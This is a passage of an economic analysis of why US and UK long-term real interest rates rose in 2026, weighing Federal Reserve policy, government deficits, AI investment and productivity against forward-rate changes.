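Changes over the autumn show this in finer detail. The American changes below run from 4 August to 2 December, and the British ones from 27 August, using Cbonds' *UK Implied Real Spot Curve 40Y*, to 16 November.

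| Period | Change in US real rate (points) | Change in UK real rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next five years | +0.58 | +0.55 |
| Years 5 to 10 | +0.44 | +0.11 |
| Years 10 to 20 | +0.24 | −0.08 |
| Years 20 to 30 | +0.11 | −0.16 |
| Years 30 to 40 | – | −0.25 |

In both countries, the increase was largest in the next five years and faded with distance. In Britain it turned into a fall.

**Federal Reserve policy** fits this pattern best. If investors expect the Fed to raise rates to slow inflation, expected short rates go up for a few years and then return to normal. MarketWatch reported that on 12 November traders put the odds of two rate increases by the end of January, normally half a point in total, at nearly 70%, up from 11% a week earlier.

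Policy expectations explain the 0.55-point rise in years five to thirty less well, because a decision about inflation in 2026 should not change the real short rate in 2045. But in Abrahams and colleagues' model, policy surprises also moved distant term premiums, so the Fed may have caused some of the distant rise even if no one revised their forecasts for the 2040s.

**Government deficits** could raise the term premium, mostly in distant forward rates, through the fiscal risk premium that Brooks sees. They also raise the real short rate by absorbing saving. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a 2009 estimate by the economist Thomas Laubach that long-term real rates rise by roughly 25 basis points for each percentage point added to the projected deficit as a share of GDP. At that rate, deficits would explain all 0.55 points only if investors had raised their deficit forecasts by about 2% of GDP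 since the end of 2025.

Deficits don't seem to have raised yields by making investors fear that the government would inflate its debt away, because that fear should have raised nominal yields by more than real ones. The thirty-year nominal yield had risen by 0.47 points for the year by 23 November, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), while the real yield had risen by 0.70 points by early December. The dates don't match exactly, and a higher liquidity premium on TIPS could explain some of the difference, but compensation for inflation over thirty years seems to have shrunk during 2026.

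**AI investment and borrowing** is the explanation that Brooks rejects. Goldman Sachs expects $7.6 trillion of AI capital spending over five years, which the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan thinks is perhaps a bigger driver of bond yields than the oil shock from the Iran war. That is about $1.5 trillion a year, compared with a US deficit of nearly $2 trillion, though companies will pay for part of the spending out of profits and not all of it will be American. Heavy investment would raise expected real short rates while the building lasted, which would be mainly before 2036. If the borrowing matters only because investors must hold more long-term bonds, it would raise the term premium instead. Brooks argues that companies' net borrowing is far below its level in the technology boom of the early 2000s, while the government's is large by historical standards.

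**Productivity** is the account closest to the AI test, and it concerns only the expected short rate. The Institute of International Finance and Barclays both argued in 2026 that AI should raise the neutral real rate. Some policymakers agree. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, quoted by Christensen and Rudebusch, modestly raised his long-run estimate of r-star because of higher productivity. Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard, whose work Dolan describes, is more doubtful. He finds that estimates of r-star have moved closely with the wage share of GDP, which is still falling. Unless that share recovers, he thinks talk of permanently higher bond yields is "probably wrong".

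If productivity were the main cause, forward rates for the 2040s and 2050s should have risen at least as much as nearer ones. That did not happen in either country in the autumn. This is evidence against productivity as the main cause in those months, but productivity could still have made a smaller contribution over the whole year.

| Account | Component | Where it should show most | Fit with 2026 |
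| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected Fed policy | Expected short rate | Next five years | Good for the near rise, poor for the distant one |
| Government deficits | Term premium and expected short rate | Distant forward rates | Possible for the distant rise |
| AI investment and borrowing | Expected short rate, or term premium | Next ten years | Possible for both |
| Productivity | Expected short rate | From when growth picks up | Possible for the distant rise, poor for the autumn |

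Comparing countries only partly helps to explain why long-term yields rose. On 1 September, they rose together in Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, and the thirty-year gilt yield reached its highest level since 1998, according to Xinhua's *UK 30-year government bond yield hits highest level since 1998* (2026). A purely American cause can't explain that. But higher energy prices and heavy public borrowing were common to several of these countries, as analysts said at the time, and AI is common to all of them, so the comparison can't easily separate these causes. The Bank of England's *What were the drivers of UK long-term interest rates in 2025?* attributes that year's changes in British long-term rates mainly to factors affecting real term premiums. If the same was true in 2026, expected short rates in the 2040s may hardly have moved.

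The yields can therefore roughly separate Fed policy from the other three explanations, but not those three from one another. A change in beliefs about AI would also fit the yields. If, at the end of 2025, investors had given no thought to a ten-point jump in real rates, and they now saw a 0.7% chance of one each year, or 19% by 2056, the rate for years five to thirty would have risen by about the same 0.55 points.
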